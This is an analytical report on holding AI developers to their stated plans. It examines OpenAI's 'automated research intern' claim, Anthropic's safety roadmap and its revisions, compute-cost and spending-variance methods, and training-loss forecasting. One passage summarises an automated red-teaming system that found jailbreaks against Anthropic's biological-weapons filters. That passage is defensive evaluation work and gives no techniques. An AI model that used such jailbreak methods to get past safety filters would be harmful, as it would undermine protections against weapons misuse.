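The warnings were honest, but they don't help anyone decide whether OpenAI succeeded. That would require knowing how much faster research had to become, on which tasks, and compared with what.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research jobs "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike Pachocki's description the year before, this definition leaves out the GPUs and doesn't require the system to speed up research significantly. A system could meet it even if checking the system's work took as long as doing the work, though OpenAI believes that its tools are speeding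 up research.

The claim is probably true as OpenAI defines it, mainly because the definition is easy to satisfy. "Can carry out" sets no minimum success rate, and "under human direction" allows any amount of help.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort researchers' requests by how long a person would take to complete them and to judge whether the system had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks. If, for example, the system succeeded on 60 per cent of these tasks and finished 45 per cent of those successes without help, it would complete only 27 per cent of all its attempts unaided (0.60 × 0.45). The definition also covers tasks that would take a person several days, which are presumably harder for the system to finish unaided.

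None of this contradicts the claim, since interns need help too. But if OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that the system would have to finish, say, half of all day-long tasks unaided, September's result would have been informative whether the system passed or failed. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The late definition did the most damage, because it left outsiders with no earlier standard they could use to challenge that assessment.

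The case also shows that being on plan is not the same as being safe. Over the same weekend, Pachocki published a post on the dangers of faster AI progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI conceded that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

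The March 2028 target has the same weakness, though OpenAI has more time to fix it. Altman said in 2025 that the company meant to build a "true automated AI researcher" and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. At the time, The Decoder described the goal as a fully autonomous system that could run its own research projects. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a researcher that "can work under human supervision". The two descriptions may be compatible, since many independent researchers have supervisors, but the second is easier to meet. If OpenAI wants people to believe the result in 2028, it should settle the definition now. It could ask an outside body to keep secret a set of 100 unpublished research problems, each of which took an experienced researcher at least a month. OpenAI could then state how many the system has to solve and how much help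 it may have.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (whether its models behave as intended) and policy. The company hopes public dates will push departments to work together on jobs they would otherwise put off. It describes the entries as public goals that it will "openly grade", not as hard commitments. The revision that introduced the Roadmap also dropped an earlier promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, wrote that he expected the move away from binding promises to upset some people.

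Anthropic has since closed five of the goals that it set on 19 February 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves their original wording:

| Goal | Original target | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way "by" 2 April |
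| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled "by" 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Beat outside bounty hunters at finding flaws in safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a respectable record, though it rests entirely on Anthropic's own assessment. For the second and third goals, Anthropic gave only a date by which the work was complete, one day after the target in one case and a week after in the other, so readers can't tell whether either was late. Any delay would be trivial, but a record like this should at least show whether the work was done on time.

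The bounty goal is the best of the five. Anthropic pays outsiders who find *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and in February it promised an in-house method that would do at least as well as all of them together. It then built an automated system and tested it on the eight questions the bounty hunters had faced, against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system won 23 of these 24 contests and drew one. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, which the published comparison leaves out. Outsiders can notice this gap because Anthropic had said in advance what it would compare.

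Anthropic graded itself more leniently on its goal involving the Constitution, its statement of how its Claude models should behave. It had promised to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data for conflicts with the document. It ran the check at first, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It had also promised to test its safety arguments thoroughly, and admits that it did so less extensively than it had intended. Dropping the check may well have been sensible, but Anthropic marked the whole goal as "retired", which doesn't distinguish a goal that stopped making sense from one that the company only partly met. Its policy requires it to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals in its Risk Reports, so it should explain in the next report which this was.

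Anthropic also said how confident it was about several goals. It was highly confident about the data report and the start of the security projects, and moderately confident about beating the bounty hunters. Over many goals, readers could use such statements to check how well the company judges its own abilities. Five goals are too few for this, and percentages would work better than adjectives.

The dates are also fixed, so they may not keep pace with AI progress. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, including automated investigation of attacks and central records of all its critical AI development, both due on 1 January. The broad programme of security improvements is not due until 1 July. If such systems do arrive in early 2027, Anthropic could meet every deadline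 and still have one for months before it finishes the security work.

No outsider has the job of grading these goals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still think the Roadmap adds significant value, because it makes it easier to see whether the company is moving towards the stronger protections it recommends for the whole industry. They suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or spending on the goals. All full-time employees can read the unredacted Roadmap and would know if Anthropic published a false verdict on its progress, which provides a partial internal check.

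### How revisions destroy a baseline

The baseline for one of the security projects changed when Anthropic moved its deadline. In April, Anthropic promised that by 15 May it would produce an inventory of what it would need to run its main work under extreme security, with a first estimate of cost and time. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on the broader security improvements. It recorded the project as complete on 30 September, saying it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had done little work on the physical security controls that the project was meant to include.

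The work was on time according to the May version but 138 days late according to the April version. There may have been a good reason for the delay. If Anthropic had replaced the old date with the new one, readers in October would have found a goal due and completed on 30 September, with no sign of an earlier date.

Small edits to a plan can also mislead readers if the developer doesn't log them. In the Roadmap's May version, Anthropic (2026) mistakenly gave one deadline as 15 September. In late July it corrected the date to 30 September and logged the correction. Without that note, anyone who had saved the earlier version could reasonably have suspected the company of quietly extending its deadline by fifteen days.

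Changes in wording are harder to spot than changes in dates. Anthropic first promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. If the company revised the text internally on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 June, the old wording would, on a plain reading, require publication by 30 May and the new wording by 30 August. The archive has both versions, so readers can judge whether the change is a clarification.

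In an earlier case, Anthropic loosened a rule after breaking it. In 2024 it disclosed on its policy's version page that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month interval it had set (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made evaluations worse. The argument may be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the miss, but someone who had only the new policy would not know that the company had exceeded the old interval.

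A version record preserves a baseline only if it gives the date of each change, the old and new wording, and the reason. Anthropic mostly provides these. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that goes back to the first version in 2023, and the version page offers *redlines*, copies with the changes marked, for several revisions. It has none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite, although that is where readers need the most help finding the changes.

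METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has stricter rules in its template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A committee would have to approve each change at least two weeks before it took effect, and the developer would keep links to every earlier version. The developer would also have to justify publicly any changes to its published safety targets and security timeline. The template ties the security timeline to expected advances in capability, which addresses the calendar problem in Anthropic's Roadmap, and includes a yearly outside audit. METR wrote it for developers behind the frontier and warns that its measures may not be adequate for frontier developers.

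A version record can preserve only what the developer wrote down. OpenAI never moved its September date, but it didn't publish the definition of an intern that it used to claim success until it announced the result, so even a perfect changelog would not have helped. Outsiders should also save their own dated copies of what developers publish, because the company that might want to revise a promise usually controls the archive too.

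## How can spending be compared with the plan?

A spending total doesn't show why spending differed from the plan. A developer can spend twice its budget because a training run failed and had to start again, because chips became more expensive, or because it decided to build something twice as large. To tell these apart, an analyst has to divide the spending by purpose, then separate the quantity bought from the price per unit.

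### What the money buys

| Part of the programme | What sets its size | Where the cost usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | The size of the models the developer releases | Research and development |
| Experiments | How many ideas researchers test, and at what scale | Research and development, mixed with the final runs |
| Serving | Customer demand | Cost of revenue |
| Staff | Headcount and pay | Every department |
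| Data | Licences and examples written by people | Research and development |
| Capital works | Sites, power and chips | The accounts of whoever owns them |

Company accounts divide spending differently. Tom's Hardware lists three main costs from Anthropic's share prospectus: the cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Compute is part of all three and is the largest expense. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts it at $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating costs for the first nine months of 2026. A finance team that budgets by accounting category and a research team that budgets by model can find different variances in the same spending.

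Capital works are easy to miss because the developer often doesn't own them. Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud* cites industry estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including about $35 billion for chips. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion. Anthropic pays rent for these chips over years, so its own capital spending would greatly understate what others are building for its programme.

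### Two ways to cost a training run

If the developer rents its chips, the calculation is:

cost = chips × hours × rental price per chip-hour

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI companies, estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the number of chips, the length of the training run and the price per chip-hour. It put these at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, because it would reach either end only if all three figures were at their lowest or all at their highest.

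Outsiders who know only the size of a run have to work out the chip-hours first. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. The 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier needs about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million.

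Halving the utilisation doubles the cost, and utilisation is hard to guess for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The same number of operations costs 20 times as much at 1 per cent as at 20 per cent, so outside estimates should become less reliable as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

A developer that owns its chips can instead charge the run for wear and electricity:

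cost = purchase price × (hours used ÷ hours of useful life) + energy

Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and network, costs $42,000 and lasts four years. That comes to about $1.20 an hour, plus perhaps 10 cents for electricity, so the same run costs about $90 million. If the developer expects to replace the chips after three years, the cost rises to about $118 million, even though the run is identical.

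Rent is usually higher than an owner's depreciation on the same chips because it also has to cover the building, borrowing costs, idle hours and profit. Rent also changes with the market. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found on-demand rental prices rising even for Nvidia chips almost two generations old. A shortage like that raises the estimated cost of a run at market rates but doesn't change an owner's depreciation. If rental prices collapse, depreciation may be higher than rent.

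Neither method measures the cash a developer needs. Buying 100,000 of these chips would cost $4.2 billion before the run began, and a 29-day run would use up only about 2 per cent of their working life. A developer can use either method, but it has to use the same one for the plan and the result. Otherwise this run could show a variance of $49 million even if everything had gone as planned.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

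The run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of what it costs to develop. Denain and Wu compared estimated spending on final runs with all research and development compute at three companies:

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

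The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training examples generated by a model), and models the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong. To allow for the delay between training and release, Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later.

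The exact percentages are uncertain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. OpenAI's total is based on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included forecasts for the last quarter of that year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs would account for about 8 per cent of it. Even so, no plausible correction would make the final runs most of the spending.

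The percentages also measure spending. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

Even a perfect forecast of the final training run could leave about 90 per cent of research compute unexplained. Experiments need a separate budget because their cost depends largely on how much compute management lets researchers use, whereas a final run has a planned size.

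### Separating quantity from price

Once the spending has been divided by purpose, a simple formula splits each variance in two:

cost variance = (Q₁ − Q₀)P₀ + (P₁ − P₀)Q₁

Q₀ and P₀ are the planned quantity and price, and Q₁ and P₁ are the actual ones. The first term is the effect of buying more or less than planned, and the second is the effect of paying a different price.

Suppose a developer plans to use 1 billion chip-hours at $2 each, for $2 billion. The price falls to $1.60, but the developer uses 2.5 billion chip-hours and spends $4 billion. The quantity effect is the extra 1.5 billion chip-hours at the planned price of $2, which adds $3 billion. The price effect is the $0.40 saving on each of the 2.5 billion chip-hours used, which subtracts $1 billion. The developer is therefore $2 billion over budget, and the whole increase comes from using more compute.

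Whether this is an overrun depends on why the developer used more chip-hours. If the board approved a model that needed 2.5 times as many operations, the programme grew and each operation became cheaper. If the model stayed the same size and the chips' utilisation fell from 40 to 16 per cent, the developer also needed 2.5 times as many chip-hours, but the extra ones produced no additional computation. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so a developer should record the planned FLOP alongside the chip-hours to tell them apart.

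The sizes of the two effects also depend on which price the developer uses to value the extra quantity. Using the actual price instead of the planned one gives a quantity effect of $2.4 billion and a price effect of −$0.4 billion. The total is still $2 billion, but $600 million has moved from the quantity effect to the price effect. The developer should choose which price to use before it knows which one makes its results look better.

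### What Anthropic has spent

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best public evidence on a frontier programme's costs. Tom's Hardware divides the compute and infrastructure bill as follows:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
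| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The total and the serving cost are Anthropic's figures, and the free-access figure is the outlet's estimate. The bottom row, which is what remains of the total, grew almost fivefold in a year, while the serving cost slightly more than doubled. The remainder combines final runs, experiments and the staff's own use of Claude, so it can't show whether any particular model went over budget.

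Even Anthropic may find the division between training and serving customers partly arbitrary, because one chip can do both. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier served customers, and that Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day. Suppose such a chip costs $30 a day, serves customers for 16 hours and trains for eight. Dividing the cost by hours assigns $10 to training. If Anthropic would have rented the chip for its customers anyway, training adds only the cost of the extra electricity, perhaps less than a dollar. Both rules are defensible, and switching between them would change the recorded cost of a model by a factor of ten or more.

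Year-on-year growth isn't a variance either, because it compares spending with the previous year's spending rather than with the plan. Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The filing links the increase to growing capacity, which is a quantity effect. An outsider without the 2026 budget can't tell how much of that growth Anthropic expected.

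Comparing costs with revenue doesn't show whether spending matches the plan. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs fell from 251 per cent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 per cent in the third. This ratio can fall because sales rise, even if every data centre is over budget.

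Compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, about $4.3 billion more than in the previous quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which was priced significantly higher than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

Anthropic paid the $5 billion for short-term capacity, and only the premium over the long-term price counts towards the price variance. If the premium was 50 per cent, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, so the price variance was $1.7 billion. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, the variance was $2.5 billion. Anthropic knows the premium, but outsiders can only try different values. Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term, so later comparisons will also need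 to separate out the premium.

### From $518 billion to $900 billion

The figures reported for Anthropic's future commitments were larger and caused more confusion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (a Reuters report) and RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) both appeared before the public filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic left the total blank, and Anthropic supplied a total a week after that filing.

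| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Six partners in a confidential draft | CNA |
| 21 October | Over $750 billion | Cloud contracts, including some still under negotiation | RTTNews |
| Late October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity | UA.News |
| Late October | $782–807 billion | The deals named in the public filing, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
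| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases | CNN Chile |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's updated total | Observer |

The amounts for the six partners in the September report add up to $518.2 billion. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Broadcom account for $413.7 billion of this, about the 80 per cent that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The rest includes a commitment of up to $84.5 billion to Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, that Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice. The "at least" total therefore included an amount that was itself a maximum.

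Setting those six amounts beside the deals in the public filing explains the whole increase to $807 billion, the figure that MarketWatch also reached:

| Change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Larger figures for Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI | $53 billion |
| Deals with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, which the September total left out | $86 billion |
| Highest estimate for further chips of Google's design, due from 2028 to 2031 | $150 billion |
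| Total | $289 billion |

Only the $53 billion is clearly growth in items that both totals counted. The Nscale and Lambda deals were probably not new in October, since thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a draft that included them but still had the lower figures for Google and Microsoft. Most of the $289 billion was therefore not a month's overrun.

The next step, to $895.4 billion, is harder to reconcile. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that sells data on private firms, explains that the new total includes short-term commitments, leases that have not yet begun and deals signed after 30 September. The minimum for Google had also risen again, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. These changes could account for the difference, but no one can check this from the published amounts.

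A fairer comparison, which uses the same two categories at both dates, still shows a large increase. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. Leases that had not yet begun, which are separate, rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion. Together they rose from roughly $105 billion to $587 billion. These totals also help resolve a disagreement about when Anthropic made the $417 billion of agreements in the table. UA.News dates them to the end of 2025, when the two categories came to only a quarter of that sum. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic made them after that date, which fits the totals much better.

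The period a total covers matters as much as the total itself. About $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, so comparing the full figure with September's ten-year estimate exaggerates the change. Contracts can also end early. SpaceXAI's capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and if Anthropic left the contract in mid-2027, it would avoid at least $55 billion of the $120.5 billion maximum.

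The most useful figure for monitoring is the amount due under Anthropic's contracts in the year to 30 September 2027. The November filings put it at $69.8 billion, and then at $70.7 billion. Compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate, so the contracts already require a large increase. Outsiders therefore have a clearly defined amount and a date to check spending against before the result is known. The figure is closer to a minimum than a forecast because Anthropic can sign further deals, though late deliveries could postpone some payments. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so investors should be able to follow its spending through the year.

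### OpenAI and the data-centre builders

There is less evidence on OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures for its 2024 compute spending add up to about $6.8 billion, including $1.8 billion for serving customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, offer a loose check. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives total costs of $34 billion. OpenAI paid close to half of that, about $17 billion, to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of the match may be luck, because OpenAI had other suppliers and some of its payments to Microsoft may not have been for compute.

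These figures show fast growth, but they don't show how well OpenAI forecasts. To judge that, an analyst would need at least two figures for the same year, such as the 2026 spending that OpenAI projected in 2024 and the amount it actually spent. Long-range totals are even less useful unless they are broken down by year and by who pays. Without that breakdown, the $1.4 trillion computing plan reported in October 2025 can't serve as a baseline for any year up to 2030. Reuters compares Anthropic's $518 billion with Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan, but OpenAI expects to share Stargate's costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, so it would pay much less than the total.

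Large technology companies publish *guidance*, the amount they expect to spend on buildings and equipment, and later report what they spent. Actual spending should be compared with the earliest guidance for the year. Suppose a company says in January that it will spend $100 billion, raises this to $130 billion in July and spends $132 billion. Its spending is less than 2 per cent above its latest guidance but 32 per cent above its first.

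The quantity and price formula also applies here. If the January plan was for 2 gigawatts at $50 billion each, and the company finished 2.2 gigawatts at $60 billion each, spending would be $32 billion above plan, with $10 billion due to the extra capacity and $22 billion to the higher price. Total spending alone would not show that most of the increase came from price, so guidance in dollars needs a matching figure for capacity.

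SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that analysts had sharply raised their forecasts of capital spending, roughly doubling the 2026 figure for Google. Those were outsiders' forecasts, so the revision shows that analysts had underestimated Google's spending, not that Google had missed its own plan.

This spending also covers much more than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding technology companies' capital spending to developers' compute bills can also count the same hardware twice. When Google buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, they appear in both Google's investment and Anthropic's expenses.

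### Poor forecasts and larger programmes

Anthropic's shortage of compute in 2026 began with a forecasting error. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth that year and was on course for 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic then rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 chips, from a rival. The forecast seems to have been wrong mainly about timing. By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, whereas steady tenfold growth would have brought it to about $20 billion. Growth then slowed, and Sacra estimates that annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, roughly nine times its level at the end of 2025, so the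 tenfold forecast may turn out close for the full year.

Paying a premium for short-term capacity is weaker evidence of bad planning, because a developer might sensibly plan to do it. Suppose a unit of long-term capacity costs $1, whether or not customers need it, and a unit of short-term capacity costs $1.50. The expected cost of waiting is $1.50 multiplied by the chance of needing the unit. The developer should therefore reserve it in advance only if that chance is above two in three, and accept that it will sometimes pay more. This assumes that short-term capacity will be available, which is risky in a shortage. Still, reserving too much could be much worse than reserving too little. Amodei has said that a company buying for tenfold yearly growth could go bankrupt if growth turned out to be fivefold.

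The rise in long-term commitments looks mainly like a deliberate change of scope. Anthropic chose to sign contracts that run for years beyond the current shortage, and it is developing a strategy, Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the property and power while it leases the computing capacity itself. Higher demand probably prompted some of these decisions, so the forecasting error and the larger programme are connected. OpenAI's tripling of its compute spending also looks deliberate, since the company committed to it in advance.

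An outsider usually has to infer from the type of contract whether extra spending is an overrun or a change of plan. The company has a better test, which is the date of approval. If the board approved a larger programme before the extra spending began, and wrote down what the money would buy, the developer has good reason to re-baseline. If the board approved it only after the money was spent, the developer should record an overrun, even if the board would have approved the spending beforehand.

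## How does a developer know during training whether a model is on course?

A developer can keep to its budget and still be training a weak model, so during pre-training engineers also watch the *loss*, a measure of the model's mistakes, and compare it with a forecast they made from much smaller runs. These forecasts can be very accurate, but it is harder to predict what the finished model will be able to do, and harder still once reinforcement learning begins.

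### Forecasting the loss

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. For each token, software calculates −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is the average of these values, so lower is better. At a loss of 1.80, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 16.5 per cent (e^−1.80).

The final loss of a well-run training run tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows. A scaling law describes that curve:

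L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

- C is the run's compute, in FLOP.
- L(C) is the loss at the end of the run.
- L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect model can't know exactly which word a writer will choose next.
- a is a positive constant that sets the size of the rest of the loss, the *reducible* part.
- b is a positive constant that sets how fast the reducible part shrinks as compute grows.

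The developer finds L∞, a and b by fitting the curve to small runs that use the same methods as the planned large one. Suppose the fit gives an L∞ of 1.70, and runs of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP ended at losses of 2.10 and 1.90. The reducible part of the loss fell from 0.40 to 0.20, so a hundred times more compute halved it, which makes b about 0.15. Another hundredfold increase, to 10²⁶ FLOP, should halve it again to 0.10, so the forecast loss for that run is 1.80.

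Now suppose the large run ends at 1.82. A miss of 0.02 is about 1 per cent of the loss and looks trivial. But the reducible part is 0.12 instead of 0.10, and the formula gives 0.12 at a much smaller compute:

10²⁶ × (0.10 ÷ 0.12)^(1/b) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run has done only as well as the developer expected from a run less than a third of its size. At the rental price used earlier, it cost about $139 million, but under the plan a model this good would have cost about $41 million. Managers should ask for loss variances to be expressed in run size and dollars, because few of them will know whether 0.02 is a lot.

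They should also ask how certain the forecast was. Two small runs can't determine three constants, so in this example the developer had to get L∞ from somewhere else. Other values fit the same two runs equally well:

| Assumed L∞ | Loss at 10²⁰ | At 10²² | At 10²³ | At 10²⁴ | Forecast at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.10 | 1.985 | 1.90 | 1.789 |
| 1.70 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.983 | 1.90 | 1.800 |
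| 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.10 | 1.979 | 1.90 | 1.814 |

If the true L∞ is 1.75, the run missed by only 0.006, and most of the apparent failure came from a bad forecast. A third run at 10²³ FLOP would hardly help to show which curve is right, because the three are almost identical there. A run at 10²⁰ FLOP would use a thousandth of the compute and separate them clearly, if such a small run still follows the same curve. Developers therefore train many small models over a wide range of sizes.

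Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this work in unusual detail. Meta trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion *parameters* (another name for weights) on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. It found the best model size at each budget and extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that it planned for its largest model. The extrapolation gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens of text, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

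Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. In Meta's formula, the best number of tokens grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.53. With the published constants, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, but raising the exponent to about 0.538 gives 16.55 trillion. However, Meta found that the exact balance between model size and data mattered less as budgets grew.

Small runs also guide the choice of *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Developers often assume that the best rate follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found departures from that line, and errors in extrapolating the rate led directly to extra compute use. A run can therefore miss its target because of a setting chosen before it began, even if every chip works. The paper also found that extrapolating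 from short runs to long ones worked better than from small models to large ones.

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the same kind of formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate. But the company published a graph instead of an error figure and withheld GPT-4's compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. A single published success also doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

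The scaling law predicts a run's final loss, but engineers need to know much sooner whether something is wrong. They can't use the same curve to judge the loss halfway through, because developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on and part of the improvement comes only then. An unfinished run therefore normally has a higher loss than a finished run that used the same compute. It is better to compare the run's loss so far with the path that loss took in smaller runs under the same schedule.

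Engineers should plot the predicted and actual loss against FLOP completed, not against the calendar. If a run has done 60 per cent of its planned computation by the date set for 75 per cent, but its loss matches the prediction for that amount of computation, the run is behind schedule but the model is learning as expected. Plotting loss this way also prevents a pause for safety reasons from being mistaken for a failure to learn.

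### Speed, failures and spikes

The chips' actual speed shows whether a run will finish on time. Meta kept its chips at 38 to 43 per cent of their peak speed while training Llama 3. In the main configuration, each of 16,384 chips sustained about 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days without interruption, or 75 days if the chips worked only 90 per cent of the time. A planner who used the advertised peak speed would have expected to finish in about four weeks.

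Stoppages were frequent. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 47 planned interruptions, for such things as software upgrades, and 419 unexpected ones:

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number |
|---|---|
| Faulty chips | 148 |
| Faults in the chips' main memory | 72 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of host machines | 32 |
| Everything else | 78 |

That is one unexpected interruption about every three hours. The chips work in sync, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart. Software then reloads the latest *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats any work done since. Meta reports that staff had to intervene significantly only three times and that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. If that share held for these 54 days, the average interruption lost less than 17 minutes of training.

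The number of failures is therefore a poor signal unless someone also records the time lost. Failures become more worrying as clusters grow. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop unexpectedly about every half an hour, and if each stop took 17 minutes, it would lose roughly half its working time. Developers planning a cluster that large can't assume they will match Llama 3's 90 per cent without explaining how their chips will fail less often or recover faster.

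Some faults don't stop the job. One slow chip can hold back thousands of others, and the delay then looks like a network problem. Midday heat changed the speed of the Llama 3 run by 1 to 2 per cent. Six of the recorded interruptions came from *silent data corruption*, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. That count excludes any cases the engineers missed.

A *loss spike* is a sudden jump in the loss, which can come from bad data, a learning rate that is too high or a numerical fault. Many spikes fade by themselves. If the loss doesn't return to its old path, engineers can go back to a checkpoint from before the jump, then skip the suspect data or change the settings. This discards the training done since the checkpoint, so repeated spikes can delay the run. Meta saw few spikes and never had to rescue the run, partly because it had chosen a simple design for stability.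 Its record is therefore useful as an example of a stable run, but it doesn't show how a developer recovers from a serious spike.

Engineers also test checkpoints on real tasks. During the Llama 3 run, Meta added more mathematics, more non-English text and newer web pages, and cut back data it had found to be lower quality. These changes were probably sensible, but each one made the run less like the small runs used to make the forecast. A developer that changes the data partway through a run should update its forecast to match.

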